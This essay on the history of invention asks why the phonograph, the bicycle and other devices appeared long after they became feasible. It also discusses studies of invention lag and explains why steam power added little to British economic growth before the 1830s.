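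A phonograph with poor fidelity could still impress an audience. According to Scientific American's *Can You Hear Me Now?*, 200 to 5,000 vibrations a second is an excellent range for intelligible speech. A tinfoil machine covers such a range very unevenly. Sagers and colleagues measured their replica with a laser and found that the horn amplified some frequencies much more than others, enough to leave regular dimples in the foil. The choice of diaphragm seems to have mattered less. Charles Smith, an amateur who built six machines from 1878 instructions, tried several materials and preferred aluminium printing plate, according to Phonozoic's *Homemade Tinfoil Phonographs*. Nobody had aluminium in 1700, but thin brass would probably have worked.

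Steady rotation matters more for music than for speech. Pitch rises and falls with speed, and a 6% change in speed shifts a tune by a semitone. Hillman wrote that the flutter of his hand-cranked replica "improves with practice". A flywheel also helps. Medieval striking clocks already used falling weights for power and a spinning fan to limit their speed, and phonograph makers eventually borrowed their spring motors from clockmakers.

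Hillman estimated that the tinfoil machine takes a professional machinist at least 100 hours to build. It would have taken longer with the tools of 1600, but the makers of elaborate clocks were used to long commissions.

### Scott's phonautograph

People recorded sound long before they could play it back. In 1807 the English physicist Thomas Young described how a pencil fixed to a vibrating rod could draw a wavy line on moving paper. By 1840 the French mathematician Jean-Marie Duhamel was scratching such lines on a soot-covered cylinder. Both men had to connect the stylus directly to the vibrating object.

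Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville, who edited and set type for a scientific publisher in Paris, found a way to record sound from the air. In 1853 or 1854, while working on a physiology textbook, he had what he called "the imprudent idea of photographing the word", according to the National Park Service's *Origins of Sound Recording*. The camera's lens was modelled on the eye, so he decided to model his device on the ear. He patented this device, the phonautograph, in 1857. A funnel led sound to a membrane of rubber, animal gut or paper, and a stylus on the membrane traced the vibrations in soot. The 1859 version had a rotating cylinder and looked much like a phonograph.

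Scott meant people to look at the traces. His patent, translated in Feaster's *Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville's Phonautograph Patent No. 31470* (2008), proposes a stenographer for the voice, a tuning aid for instruments, and patterns for embroidery, jewellery and lampshades. He later admitted that he had added the decorative uses rashly, on the advice of friends. By 1859 scientists had adopted the instrument for studying acoustics, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Neither Scott nor his contemporaries thought of playing the traces back, according to First Sounds, the research group that tracked down the traces. In 2008 the group used a computer to play "Au Clair de la Lune" from a tracing that Scott had made on 9 April 1860. The sound is crude but recognisable.

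Scott had come very close, even proposing to copy his traces by photography or by transferring them to stone. In April 1877 the French poet Charles Cros deposited a sealed plan to use photography to engrave a soot tracing into metal and let a needle follow the groove, but he did not build the machine.

Edison came to the phonograph through his work on the telegraph. He had designed a device that recorded messages as dents in paper and could retransmit them, and in July 1877 he filed a British specification for a telephone version. The National Park Service has found nothing to show whether he knew of the phonautograph that year. At some point he wrote beside a passage about the phonautograph that it "never gives true record".

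### Copying the mouth and copying the ear

Sterne (2003) argues in *The Audible Past* that inventors first had to change what they were trying to reproduce. Builders of talking machines had tried to reproduce the cause of speech. Between 1770 and 1790, four men in Europe, apparently unaware of one another, built working models of the vocal organs. The English physician Erasmus Darwin gave his a wooden mouth, leather lips and a ribbon for a tongue, and it could pronounce b, p, m and a. Joseph Faber's Euphonia, first shown in 1841, had a keyboard, and it sang "God Save the Queen" in London in 1846, according to Acoustics Today. Mechanical music worked similarly. Moyer's *Recorded Music* mentions a water-powered organ, built by Persian scholars in the ninth century, that played from a rotating cylinder. The cylinder held instructions for the organ, not a record of sound.

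A machine that imitates the mouth can make only the sounds its builder has worked out how to produce. A diaphragm responds to pressure from any source, whether a voice, a violin or a slammed door, so its builder doesn't need to know how the mouth forms speech. Sterne links the change from imitating the mouth to using a diaphragm to nineteenth-century research on hearing, which treated sound as an effect on the ear regardless of its source.

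Alexander Graham Bell tried both approaches. As boys in Edinburgh, he and his brother built an artificial mouth that cried "mamma" so well that a neighbour came to look for the baby. In 1874, he and the ear specialist Clarence Blake attached a stylus to the middle ear of a corpse and traced speech on smoked glass. Bell noticed that the thin eardrum could move bones far heavier than itself and concluded that a larger membrane might move a piece of iron in front of an electromagnet (Everrett, 2019, *Writing sound with a human ear*). This idea led him to the telephone.

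Sterne convincingly explains why so much skill went into artificial mouths, but the change he describes cannot account for the whole delay. Scott had copied the eardrum by 1857, twenty years before Edison's phonograph. Bell had already remarked in a lecture that a tool following the curves of a tracing would reproduce the sound. After Edison's success, Bell lamented that "the thought never occurred to me to indent a substance".

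The new science may also have discouraged people. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the inner ear to a piano with a separate string for each pitch, and Bell considered imitating it with a musical-box comb of 3,000 to 5,000 teeth. Emile Berliner, who later invented the gramophone, complained that such theories made speech seem too complex for any machine. The telephone of 1876 proved that a single vibrating plate could reproduce speech.

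### Did anyone want one?

Chanan, in *Chanan on the Invention of Recording*, objects that a list of old parts hardly explains why the phonograph came when it did, or else implies that it only needed the right genius. He calls this bad history. He argues that social, economic and cultural circumstances direct an inventor's imagination, and that several people are usually working on similar problems at once, as Cros and Edison were. Edison's trade also supports the argument, because the telegraph business, which did not exist in 1600, rewarded anyone who could store and repeat messages. The criticism is slightly unfair to Read and Welch, who also blame the social distance between European scientists and the craftsmen who could have used their discoveries.

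People had wanted to store speech for centuries before the phonograph. In 1589 the Italian scientist Giambattista della Porta imagined keeping words in lead pipes until somebody removed the lid. Cyrano de Bergerac's story of a voyage to the Moon, which Read and Welch date to 1649, has clockwork talking books that the narrator hangs from his ears while he walks. Talking machines could also earn some money. Faber and then his relatives exhibited one, the Euphonia, for more than forty years, and a phonograph would have spoken more naturally. A showman or a prince might have paid for a phonograph in 1700, although nobody then needed one to dictate office letters.

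### Idea, demand or part?

The best way to test whether a missing part delayed the phonograph would be to give craftsmen a description of it and only the tools and materials of 1600, and see whether they could build one. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and the replicas of 1977 and 2011 relied on modern workshops. If the delay was instead due to a lack of demand, historians should find workable designs that their inventors abandoned or could not finance. They have found many fantasies from before 1877, but no such design.

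If the phonograph came late because no one had thought of it, people who had all the parts should have overlooked it, and others should have copied it quickly once they heard of it. Both happened. Erasmus Darwin wanted to build a talking machine and had tinfoil, which he put in his mouth in balls to find the position for each letter. In July 1878, seven months after Edison demonstrated the phonograph at the offices of Scientific American, the magazine printed instructions for building one at home, according to *"Scientific American" Tinfoil Phonograph*.

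Two men thought of the phonograph independently within a few months of each other. That would be odd if the idea could have occurred to anyone over three centuries, which suggests that the timing was not only chance. The telephone is the most likely trigger, because it gave people reason to believe that a diaphragm could reproduce sound. Two inventors are too few to rule out coincidence, but the lack of the idea, and of confidence that anything so simple would work, explains more of the delay than the lack of a part or a market.

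One possible exception is a machine that Georg Theodor Jacob Müller demonstrated in Germany in the 1780s. In May 2026 the audio historian Patrick Feaster suggested that it had recorded speech. Scientific American's *Edison may not have been the first to record the human voice* reports that visitors who spoke a few words into the machine heard them come back, apparently in their own voices, and that Müller said it contained an artificial ear. Witnesses assumed it was a trick, and the machine has not survived. A hidden accomplice would be a simpler explanation, and would also account for the arias and answers to riddles in the performance. Feaster considers the evidence inconclusive.

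An invention's feasibility date is the earliest date at which a skilled team could have built a working example with the knowledge and materials of its time. The team must be allowed to know what it is trying to build, or no invention could ever count as late. For the phonograph, the date depends on what "working" means:

| Machine | Rough feasibility date | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-turned cylinder that repeats a few loud words | 1500 to 1600 | A marvel for courts and fairs |
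| A clockwork machine that records clear speech and simple tunes in wax | 1700s, after years of trials | Keeping voices, studying languages and songs |
| A player with cheap copies of professional performances | 1840s or 1850s | Music at home |

The date for the simplest machine is fairly certain, because it needs only foil, a membrane and good metalwork. Ancient craftsmen might have recorded a few seconds of sound on a strip of foil or wax, but that is a guess. The date for the wax machine is less certain, since Bell and Tainter had better tools than earlier craftsmen and still needed years to develop it. Cheap copies probably required electroplating, which from about 1840 let manufacturers make an exact metal mould of a delicate surface. Without moulds, a singer would have had to repeat a song for almost every customer, as many performers did for the cylinder companies of the 1890s. A phonograph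 in 1600 would therefore have changed little about how families made music at home.

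## How long do inventions wait after they become possible, and why?

Craftsmen could probably have built a crude phonograph about three centuries before Edison did. The gap between an invention's feasibility date and its appearance is its invention lag. If lags that long are normal, people in every period, including this one, could make many things that nobody has made. If they are rare, someone who knows which parts and materials have just become available can guess fairly well what will appear next.

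In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok used the title phrase for ideas that somebody could have had much earlier. He distinguished them from ideas ahead of their time, such as the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but could not build, and from ideas "in the air", which several people had at once. His examples include experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have invented but which took off only in the 1960s, and randomised medical trials, which Tabarrok could imagine one of Aristotle's students proposing. He suspects that such ideas face an extra obstacle, because people ask why, if the idea is so good, nobody has done it before.

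Claims that an invention could have come much earlier are hard to check. A doctor in 1600 could have assigned treatments by tossing a coin, but a randomised trial would also have required many patients with the same diagnosis and some notion of how large a difference chance alone could produce. Researchers had both by the 1920s, when agricultural science, clinical medicine, educational psychology and political science all took up randomised trials within a few years of one another.

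### The bicycle and its bearings

Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, drew many readers to the subject with an essay on the bicycle. Crawford (2019) could find no scientific discovery that the bicycle had to wait for, yet the familiar kind with a chain sold successfully only from 1885. He rejected the common explanation that bad roads were the main cause of the delay, because roads improved after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. He also rejected the explanation that horses were a cheap alternative, since a horse cost more to buy and much more to keep.

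For centuries, inventors had wanted a vehicle powered by human muscle. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described one in the early 1400s, and several people built them in the 1700s. But these inventors all copied the carriage, and a four-wheeled carriage is too heavy for its passengers to propel far. In 1817 Karl Drais, a baron in the German state of Baden, tried something closer to a mechanical horse. His machine, the draisine, had two wheels in line and a seat between them, and the rider pushed off the ground with his feet.

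The first draisine may have depended on a recent invention, the ball bearing. It was mostly wood, with iron tyres, and the Romans had both materials. But it reportedly also ran on brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction. The computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed this out to Crawford, who later reported the correction in The Roots of Progress' *Epistemic standards*. The Welsh ironmaster Philip Vaughan had patented a ball bearing for carriage axles only in 1794. If Drais needed such bearings, he was at most a couple of decades late, so there is hardly any delay to explain.

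The correction itself seems mistaken. The historian Hans-Erhard Lessing, in Cycling UK's *The First Bicycle* (2017), lists "brass bushings and oiling points" among the machine's features. A bushing is a plain metal sleeve in which an axle turns. Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* also describes plain bearings rather than balls or rollers. Clockmakers had long run steel pivots in brass holes, so a good workshop in 1600 could have made a bushing. Different assumptions about this one small part therefore change the estimated lag from many centuries to about twenty years, and then back to at least two hundred. Crawford concluded that anyone who claims an invention could have come earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process, since any of them might have been the obstacle.

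The wait for pedals is even stranger than the wait for the draisine. Drais built two four-wheeled carriages before his two-wheeler, and the second, in 1816, had cranks on the rear axle that a passenger turned with his feet. Yet nobody is known for certain to have put foot cranks on a machine with two wheels in line until the 1860s. Riders may have been afraid to take both feet off the ground. Towns had also begun fining people who rode on footpaths, and the craze had ended by 1820, so few inventors had much reason to improve the machine.

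### When does a delay need an explanation?

Crawford is no longer surprised by how long the bicycle took. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* he sets out a model of a normal wait. He starts counting only once an invention is technically possible, which depends on science, components, materials and manufacturing methods, and has a market at a price that someone will pay.

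Once an invention is possible, making it is a matter of chance, with odds that depend on circumstances. Someone has to have the idea, be free to work on it, find money and survive a series of failures. The search goes faster when more people do research, they hear of each other's results quickly and the reward is large. Taboos slow it down. Crawford compares inventors to the molecules of a gas, whose individual paths nobody can predict but whose average behavior is determined by temperature and pressure.

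He concludes that a wait of several years is normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. He is not surprised that more than fifty years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, or that more than ten passed between the discovery of penicillin and its use as a drug. Long waits for things with small markets, such as wheeled suitcases, do not surprise him either. He finds a long wait puzzling when the invention would have had an obvious effect on a major industry, as the cotton gin did.

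The market gate excludes many supposed cases of delay, such as Rome's lack of steam power. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, but it was too weak to be of use to a Roman mine owner. Crawford cites an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force.

One of Crawford's readers objected that the model can explain any delay by social conditions, and so cannot be proved wrong. This is largely true of the model as Crawford states it. He gives no figures for how much a taboo or a shortage of researchers should lengthen a wait, and he says he cannot immediately think of a gap the model fails to explain. The model is more useful as a list of things to check before calling an invention late. Crawford suggested that an economics student could quantify it and identify the true outliers.

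### Potter's dates for 166 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, came close to doing this in 2026. He used the list of about 190 inventions from his earlier article, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). That list came from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with profound and lasting effects, and included only those made between 1800 and 1970. For each invention, he asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, when a skilled team could have built a working example within five years.

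For 166 of the inventions, the model gave an earliest plausible date, by which a team might have made the invention, and a later date by which making it would have been straightforward. The earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the real one for 64% of the inventions, and the later date was for 90%. Thirty inventions had gaps of more than 100 years, and eight had gaps of more than 1,000.

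Tabarrok found this reassuring. In his 2026 sequel, *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two*, he writes that most useful technologies arrive quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which engineers had by about 1880. Powered flight was therefore feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew. The inventions furthest behind their time include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns.

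About 60 of the 166 inventions appeared more than 50 years after the earliest plausible date, a delay longer than most people's working lives, but only about 17 appeared that long after the straightforward date. Whether the results are reassuring therefore depends greatly on how hard the imagined team is willing to work.

Lags were shorter for inventions made after 1900. Crawford's model predicts this, because far more people were doing research and they could communicate faster. But lags were also shorter because many twentieth-century inventions depend on other recent inventions. For example, a device that contains a transistor can't have been a century late, because the transistor was invented in 1947.

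Potter published his prompt and the model's full answer for every invention, so specialists can check the reasoning behind each date. They may find much to dispute, since all the dates come from one model. If the model overlooks a necessary part, as Crawford did with the draisine, its date for when the invention became possible will be too early, which exaggerates the lag. If it overlooks a simpler way to build the device, the date will be too late. These mistakes might not cancel out over 166 inventions, because a single model is likely to repeat the same kind of mistake. The model also has information about when each device was actually invented, which may bias its estimates towards those dates. Asking several models and a panel of engineers would show how much the estimates vary.

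The question is also about a working example, and something can work without being useful. A Roman builder could have laid iron rods in a concrete beam, but Roman smiths hammered their iron out of small lumps, so the rods would probably have cost more than a stone arch that did the same job. A Greek doctor could have heard a patient's heart clearly through a hollow tube, but would have learned very little without comparing the sounds with what was found in the body after death. René Laennec, who listened through a roll of paper in 1816, could make those comparisons because he worked in a Paris hospital where he opened the bodies of patients who died. The gaps of over 1,000 years are therefore probably the study's least reliable numbers for how long people went without something they could have used.

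### Inventions that nobody has made yet

Even with better dating, Potter's list would still include only things that somebody eventually invented. An idea that became feasible in 1850 but that nobody has had yet is missing from the list, although its lag is already longer than most of those on it.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that every feasible idea has a 1% chance each year that somebody will find it. The average wait is then 1/0.01 = 100 years. Suppose also that the number of ideas that become feasible each year grows by 3% a year, because each new material or component makes others possible. If 1,000 ideas become feasible this year, the numbers look like this:

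| When the ideas became feasible | How many there were | How many are still unfound | How many people find this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25 years ago | 472 | 368 | 3.7 |
| 50 years ago | 223 | 135 | 1.4 |
| 100 years ago | 50 | 18 | 0.2 |

Most of this year's inventions come from recent ideas, because there are so many more of those. The number of finds falls by about 4% for each extra year of age. Ideas that are a year older were 3% scarcer to begin with, and people have already found another 1% of them. The average gap among the inventions that people actually make is therefore

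1 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25 years.

Of these inventions, 86% had waited less than 50 years, but the average idea waits a century, and three quarters of all the ideas that have ever been feasible are still unfound. A historian who studied only these inventions might wrongly conclude that people seldom overlook anything for long.

The result hardly changes if ideas are much harder to find. If an idea has a 0.1% chance of being found each year, it waits 1,000 years on average, but the average gap among actual inventions is 1/(0.001 + 0.03), or about 32 years. If the chance is 10%, the averages are 10 years and about 8. Short gaps on a list of inventions are therefore good evidence about ideas that are easy to find, but almost no evidence about harder ones.

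The real figures do not fit this calculation exactly. It predicts gaps of over 100 years for about 2% of inventions and gaps of over 1,000 years for practically none, whereas 18% of the inventions in Potter's study have gaps of over 100 years. Ideas clearly differ in how hard they are to find, and the supply of feasible ones cannot have grown by 3% a year since antiquity. Still, the bias clearly makes waits look shorter than they are.

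Nobody can list the missing inventions, but some people have tried to show that they must exist. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Anachronistic Science*, points to a computer that the engineer Danny Hillis built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of rods and wooden spools. The Greeks could have built one, though Kelly admits they would have had no use for it. He infers that people today could already build some future technology if they knew how to put it together. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how many of these inventions would be worth having, or whether AI could find them faster than people have.

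### Why inventions come late

A missing part is the easiest cause of delay to establish, because people who lacked it will often have tried and failed. Crawford's best example is the electronic computer. During the Second World War, armies badly needed faster calculation, and IBM and Harvard completed a large machine built from relays, which are electrical switches with moving parts. The ENIAC, finished in 1945, used vacuum tubes, which have no moving parts, and was about 600 times faster at division and more than 2,000 times faster at multiplication. Crawford concludes that the computer could not have existed before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He is unsure whether another 38 years passed because engineers needed more reliable tubes or because they had not yet had the idea.

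Missing demand is harder to demonstrate. Lessing, in *What Led to the Invention of the Early Bicycle?*, argues that Drais turned to vehicles because horses had become too expensive to feed. Crawford doubted this because Drais had been working on the problem for years before the terrible harvest of 1816. Lessing, however, dates the bad harvests from 1812, the year Drais took up the subject, and adds that armies marching through Baden ate much of what there was. When harvests recovered after 1817, horses came back and the draisine declined. The timing fits well with both the start of Drais's work and the draisine's decline, but he left no record of why he began. He did say that he got the idea of two wheels from ice-skating.

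Some inventions wait because nobody has yet identified the problem they solve. A surgical mask is a piece of gauze with strings, and people had covered their faces against dust and bad smells since antiquity. But a surgeon had no reason to cover his mouth for the patient's sake until he believed that germs caused infection and that his breath carried them. In 1897 the German bacteriologist Carl Flügge showed that ordinary speech sprays droplets containing bacteria, and the surgeon Johann Mikulicz was operating in a gauze mask before the end of that year. The mask could have been made thousands of years earlier, but it appeared soon after the problem was understood.

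The maser, which amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, had to wait for physicists and electrical engineers to combine their knowledge. Albert Einstein worked out in 1917 that light of the right frequency can make an excited atom or molecule emit more light of the same kind. But few physicists or electrical engineers knew both quantum theory and how to build amplifiers and resonators. Wartime radar work brought the two groups into the same laboratories. According to Hackaday's *The Amazing Maser* (2026), the device grew out of radar research, and Charles Townes and others at Columbia University completed one in 1953 with ammonia gas in a metal cavity.

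Some inventions are delayed because testing them can kill people. With anaesthetics, a dose only slightly larger than the one needed for surgery can stop a patient's breathing. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū spent about twenty years developing a herbal anaesthetic before he used it to remove a breast tumour in 1804, and his wife is said to have gone blind after volunteering for his trials. But danger doesn't fully explain the delay. Chemists had known how to make ether since the 1540s, and by the early nineteenth century many people had taken the risk of inhaling it at parties without concluding that it could be used in surgery. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but more than forty years passed before anyone in Europe or America tried it.

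Other inventions apparently waited because nobody thought of them. Walter Hunt patented the safety pin in 1849, reportedly after a few hours of bending wire. But people in the Bronze Age already fastened their cloaks with brooches that had a spring and a catch, so Hunt's main addition was a cap to cover the point. The timing may also have depended on cheap factory-made wire.

The flying shuttle is a better example. In 1733 John Kay found a way for a weaver to send the thread across a loom by pulling a cord instead of passing it by hand. Crawford quotes the historian Anton Howes's observation that Kay added only some wood and string. Kay applied the device to wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Millions of weavers had worked without it for 5,000 years. Kay had no special training and little prospect of reward, and angry weavers drove him out of the country.

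Howes concludes that people usually fail to innovate because it does not occur to them. That may be right, but historians can reach this explanation only by ruling out all others, and they could always discover an obstacle they had missed. Crawford was long puzzled that navies had no good system of flag signals until the late 1700s. Howes resolved the puzzle by pointing out that sailors could not read distant flags until ships carried telescopes.

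### What simultaneous invention shows

Two or more people often think of the same invention at the same time, which is evidence against the view that inventions often come late because nobody had thought of them. In his 2025 article, Potter found that 105 of his 190 inventions had more than one serious and apparently independent attempt behind them. He counted written proposals only if the mechanism could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38% of the 190, at least two attempts succeeded or nearly did. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. The share changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for machines, chemicals and medicines.

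This would be surprising if important ideas had only the 1% yearly chance used in the calculation above, because a second inventor would appear within ten years of the first only about 10% of the time. Some of the rival inventors Potter describes were more than ten years apart, and he admits he could not always tell whether they worked independently. Even so, the yearly chance for important inventions was probably well above 1%, which supports the view that most of them were made fairly soon after they became possible.

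Different people come up with the same ordinary idea far less often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already published the work they were doing. Since they were on average perhaps halfway through, the chance of this happening over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who register each protein model before publication, worked on the same protein independently in 2.9% of cases. For American patents, disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02%. Clancy also roughly estimates that other people reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions over the following decade, or close to 1% a year. That figure could be too low, since inventors who find an existing patent usually stop work.

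He then asks what would happen if the first discoverer had given up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish the idea, it has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, as it might be for an idea that everyone recognises as important, this falls to 12%. Potter's high figure is compatible with Clancy's low ones because Potter's list contains only inventions that turned out to be very important.

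But an invention can have rival inventors and still be late, as nearly all the late inventions described above did. In Paris the surgeon Paul Berger put on a mask in the same year as Mikulicz. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, also built a maser, and they shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Townes. Three Americans, Crawford Long, Horace Wells and William Morton, began using ether or nitrous oxide on patients between 1842 and 1846, three centuries after chemists first made ether. Charles Rowley of Birmingham patented a similar safety pin six months after Hunt, though he may have heard of Hunt's. As with Edison and Cros and the phonograph, rivals indicate that some obstacle had recently disappeared, but not whether it was the lack of a part, the lack of a market or a belief that the thing was impossible. Such a belief can persist for centuries after the materials are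 ready.

Clancy thinks people are most likely to miss ideas that look important only afterwards. Few people search for them, so if one researcher gives up, a long time may pass before another tries. Potter regards his own results as weak evidence against this. Rivals were common throughout his list of discoveries, which includes some, such as electrical induction, whose importance people recognised only later. But he did not directly compare these with discoveries whose importance people recognised at the time, and his list could not have included an idea that everyone missed.

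The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians largely apart for decades, which provides some evidence about what experts can miss. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. In 1990, as contact resumed, Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

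## How did the Industrial Revolution change society, and who saw it coming?

The flying shuttle and Watt's steam engine, however late they came, were both part of the Industrial Revolution, Britain's change from making goods by hand to making them with powered machines. Historians usually date it from the 1760s to somewhere between 1830 and 1850. By 1900 the country looked very different:

| | 1700 | 1800 | 1900 |
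|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head in Britain (1990 dollars) | 1,600 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| Population of England and Wales | 6 million | 9 million | 32.5 million |
| Share of people living in towns | 17% | 28% | 77% |
| Share of men working in farming | 47% | 40% | about 11% |

The income figures are adjusted for price changes and come from a 2015 reconstruction of British national income by Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors, except the 1900 figure, which comes from the economist Angus Maddison's tables. The population figures for 1700 and 1800 come from DeLong's *England ca. 1900 as the Only True Steampower-Industrial Society EVAR*, and the 1901 count comes from Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales, General Report with Appendices*. The urban shares for 1700 and 1800 cover English towns of at least 5,000 people, while the 1901 census counted everyone in an urban district,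 so part of the rise between 1800 and 1901 comes from the change in definition. The farming figure for the early eighteenth century comes from Shaw-Taylor (2024), *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, and the one for 1800 comes from Wrigley (2003), *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*.

These changes were large but slow. Broadberry (2022) calculates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that income per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, income takes about 145 years to double and rises by about a fifth over a forty-year working life. The price of wheat could double in two or three years. Economists used to think growth was faster. A standard 1962 account estimated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831, but Crafts reduced this to 29% in 1985. The growth was unusual mainly because the population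 was growing too. In earlier periods, such as the decades after the Black Death, income per head had risen quickly when fewer people shared the land.

Most of the move out of farming also came before the factories. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, reports that 43% of men already worked in manufacturing and construction in 1701, compared with 16% in France. They were mostly weavers, shoemakers, smiths and carpenters who worked by hand. The share hardly changed over the next two centuries, because machines let the same proportion of men make far more goods. Norfolk was the most industrial county in 1700, but over the next century much of the south and east lost its cloth-making to the coalfields of Lancashire and Yorkshire. Shaw-Taylor's figures leave out women, who had spun most of the country's yarn by hand and lost much of that work to machines from the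 1780s.

### Why steam mattered so little before 1830

Crafts estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of output per worker. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the published figures:

| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
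| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for about a fifteenth of that growth. In the 1850s and 1860s, steam accounted for roughly a third of growth. Its contribution peaked about a hundred years after Watt patented his engine in 1769.

The arithmetic shows why the early figures are so low. To find what extra engines added, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners. Between 1800 and 1830 horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but the engines earned only 0.4% of national income:

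3.9 × 0.004 = 0.016 points a year.

Horsepower per worker again grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. By then stationary engines accounted for 2.2% of national income, so the same growth rate added 0.086 percentage points, more than five times as much as before.

Crafts measured efficiency gains in steam engines by the money they saved. In 1900 prices, one horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. British industry used 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8% of national income. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

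In 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. A mill owner beside a good river already had cheap power and little reason to expect that steam would soon undercut it, because engines were not getting cheaper to install. Crafts found that installation cost £56 per horsepower in 1800 and £60 in 1830. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. Cornish tin mines, which had to ship in their coal, adopted high-pressure engines early in the century, but these did not pay in textile mills until a stronger boiler arrived in the 1840s. Engineers learned only around 1850, from the new theory of heat, why higher pressure saved fuel. Over the next fifty years they raised the maximum pressure in textile mills from 60 to 200 pounds per square inch.

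A fast-growing industry adds little to overall economic growth while it is small. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers. Wrigley quotes Mokyr's calculation for an imaginary economy in which a modern sector starts at a tenth of output and grows by 4% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. The two parts take 74 years to become equal in size, and even then the whole economy grows by only 2.5% a year.

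Railways provided much of the later gain from steam. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. In the 2003 draft of his study, Crafts attributed about two thirds of steam's contribution in 1850–1870 to railways and the rest to stationary engines. Railways also changed how people kept time, an effect that hardly appears in such figures. Towns had kept their own time by the sun, with Bristol about ten minutes behind London, until railway companies needed a common timetable. The Great Western Railway adopted London time in 1840, and Parliament made it the legal time across Great Britain in 1880. It is hard to see how anyone looking at a mine pump in 1769 could have predicted a national standard time.

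### Why Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to stop

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first commercial engines began operating. According to Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Smith and the two other great economists of the period, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all dismissed the possibility of anything like the growth that followed. Wrigley thinks that people in the 1790s, who all knew about the revolution in France, would have been astonished to learn that there was one in England.

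Smith thought that every country could reach a "full complement of riches", set by its soil, climate and position. As a country approached this limit, good investments would run out, and profits and wages would both fall. He was generalising from Holland, the most advanced economy he knew. The Dutch government could borrow at 2%, while the government of England, a poorer country, paid 3%, which suggested that Dutch savers had fewer profitable uses for their money. Holland did stagnate. Wrigley reports that 34% of Dutch people lived in towns in 1700, more than in England a century later, and that the share fell to under 30% by 1800.

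Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population would grow faster than the food supply. Ricardo gave the clearest explanation of why in 1817. Suppose the first hundred workers in a valley farm its best land and each grow enough for three people. The next hundred farm stonier ground and each grow enough for two. A third hundred, on the hillside, grow only enough for themselves. An employer earns nothing by hiring that last group, so he stops investing. Better ploughs can raise all these yields, but then the population grows and farmers move to even poorer land. Ricardo concluded that the "laws of nature" had limited what land could produce.

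Wrigley thinks this reasoning was correct for what he calls an organic economy, one that gets almost all its materials and energy from plants and animals. Land supplied food, wool, leather and timber. It also fed the horses that pulled ploughs and carts, and grew the wood that ironmasters burned to smelt ore. Using more land for one of these left less for the others. Plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the sunlight that reaches them. Wrigley estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could supply at most as much energy a year as 40 million tons of coal, and that people could use only part of it.

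Coal removed the limit because it contains millions of years of plant growth. Wrigley cites a rule that one ton of coal a year replaces the wood from one hectare of forest. British mines were producing over 20 million tons a year by the early nineteenth century. Replacing that coal with firewood would have taken some 20 million hectares of forest, most of the area of Great Britain. In 1913 the mines produced 287 million tons.

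The economists knew about coal, which Londoners had burned for two centuries, but for most of that time it was only a cheap, dirty substitute for firewood. It could not plough a field or turn a spindle until engines converted heat into motion. Crafts's figures show that those engines were still few when Ricardo wrote, so the mistake was understandable. Some historians of economics also read the three as less gloomy, because they placed the end of growth so far ahead that it may have been more a theoretical device than a forecast. Even in 1848, with railways across England, John Stuart Mill still argued that the limits of land must eventually restrain manufacturing too.

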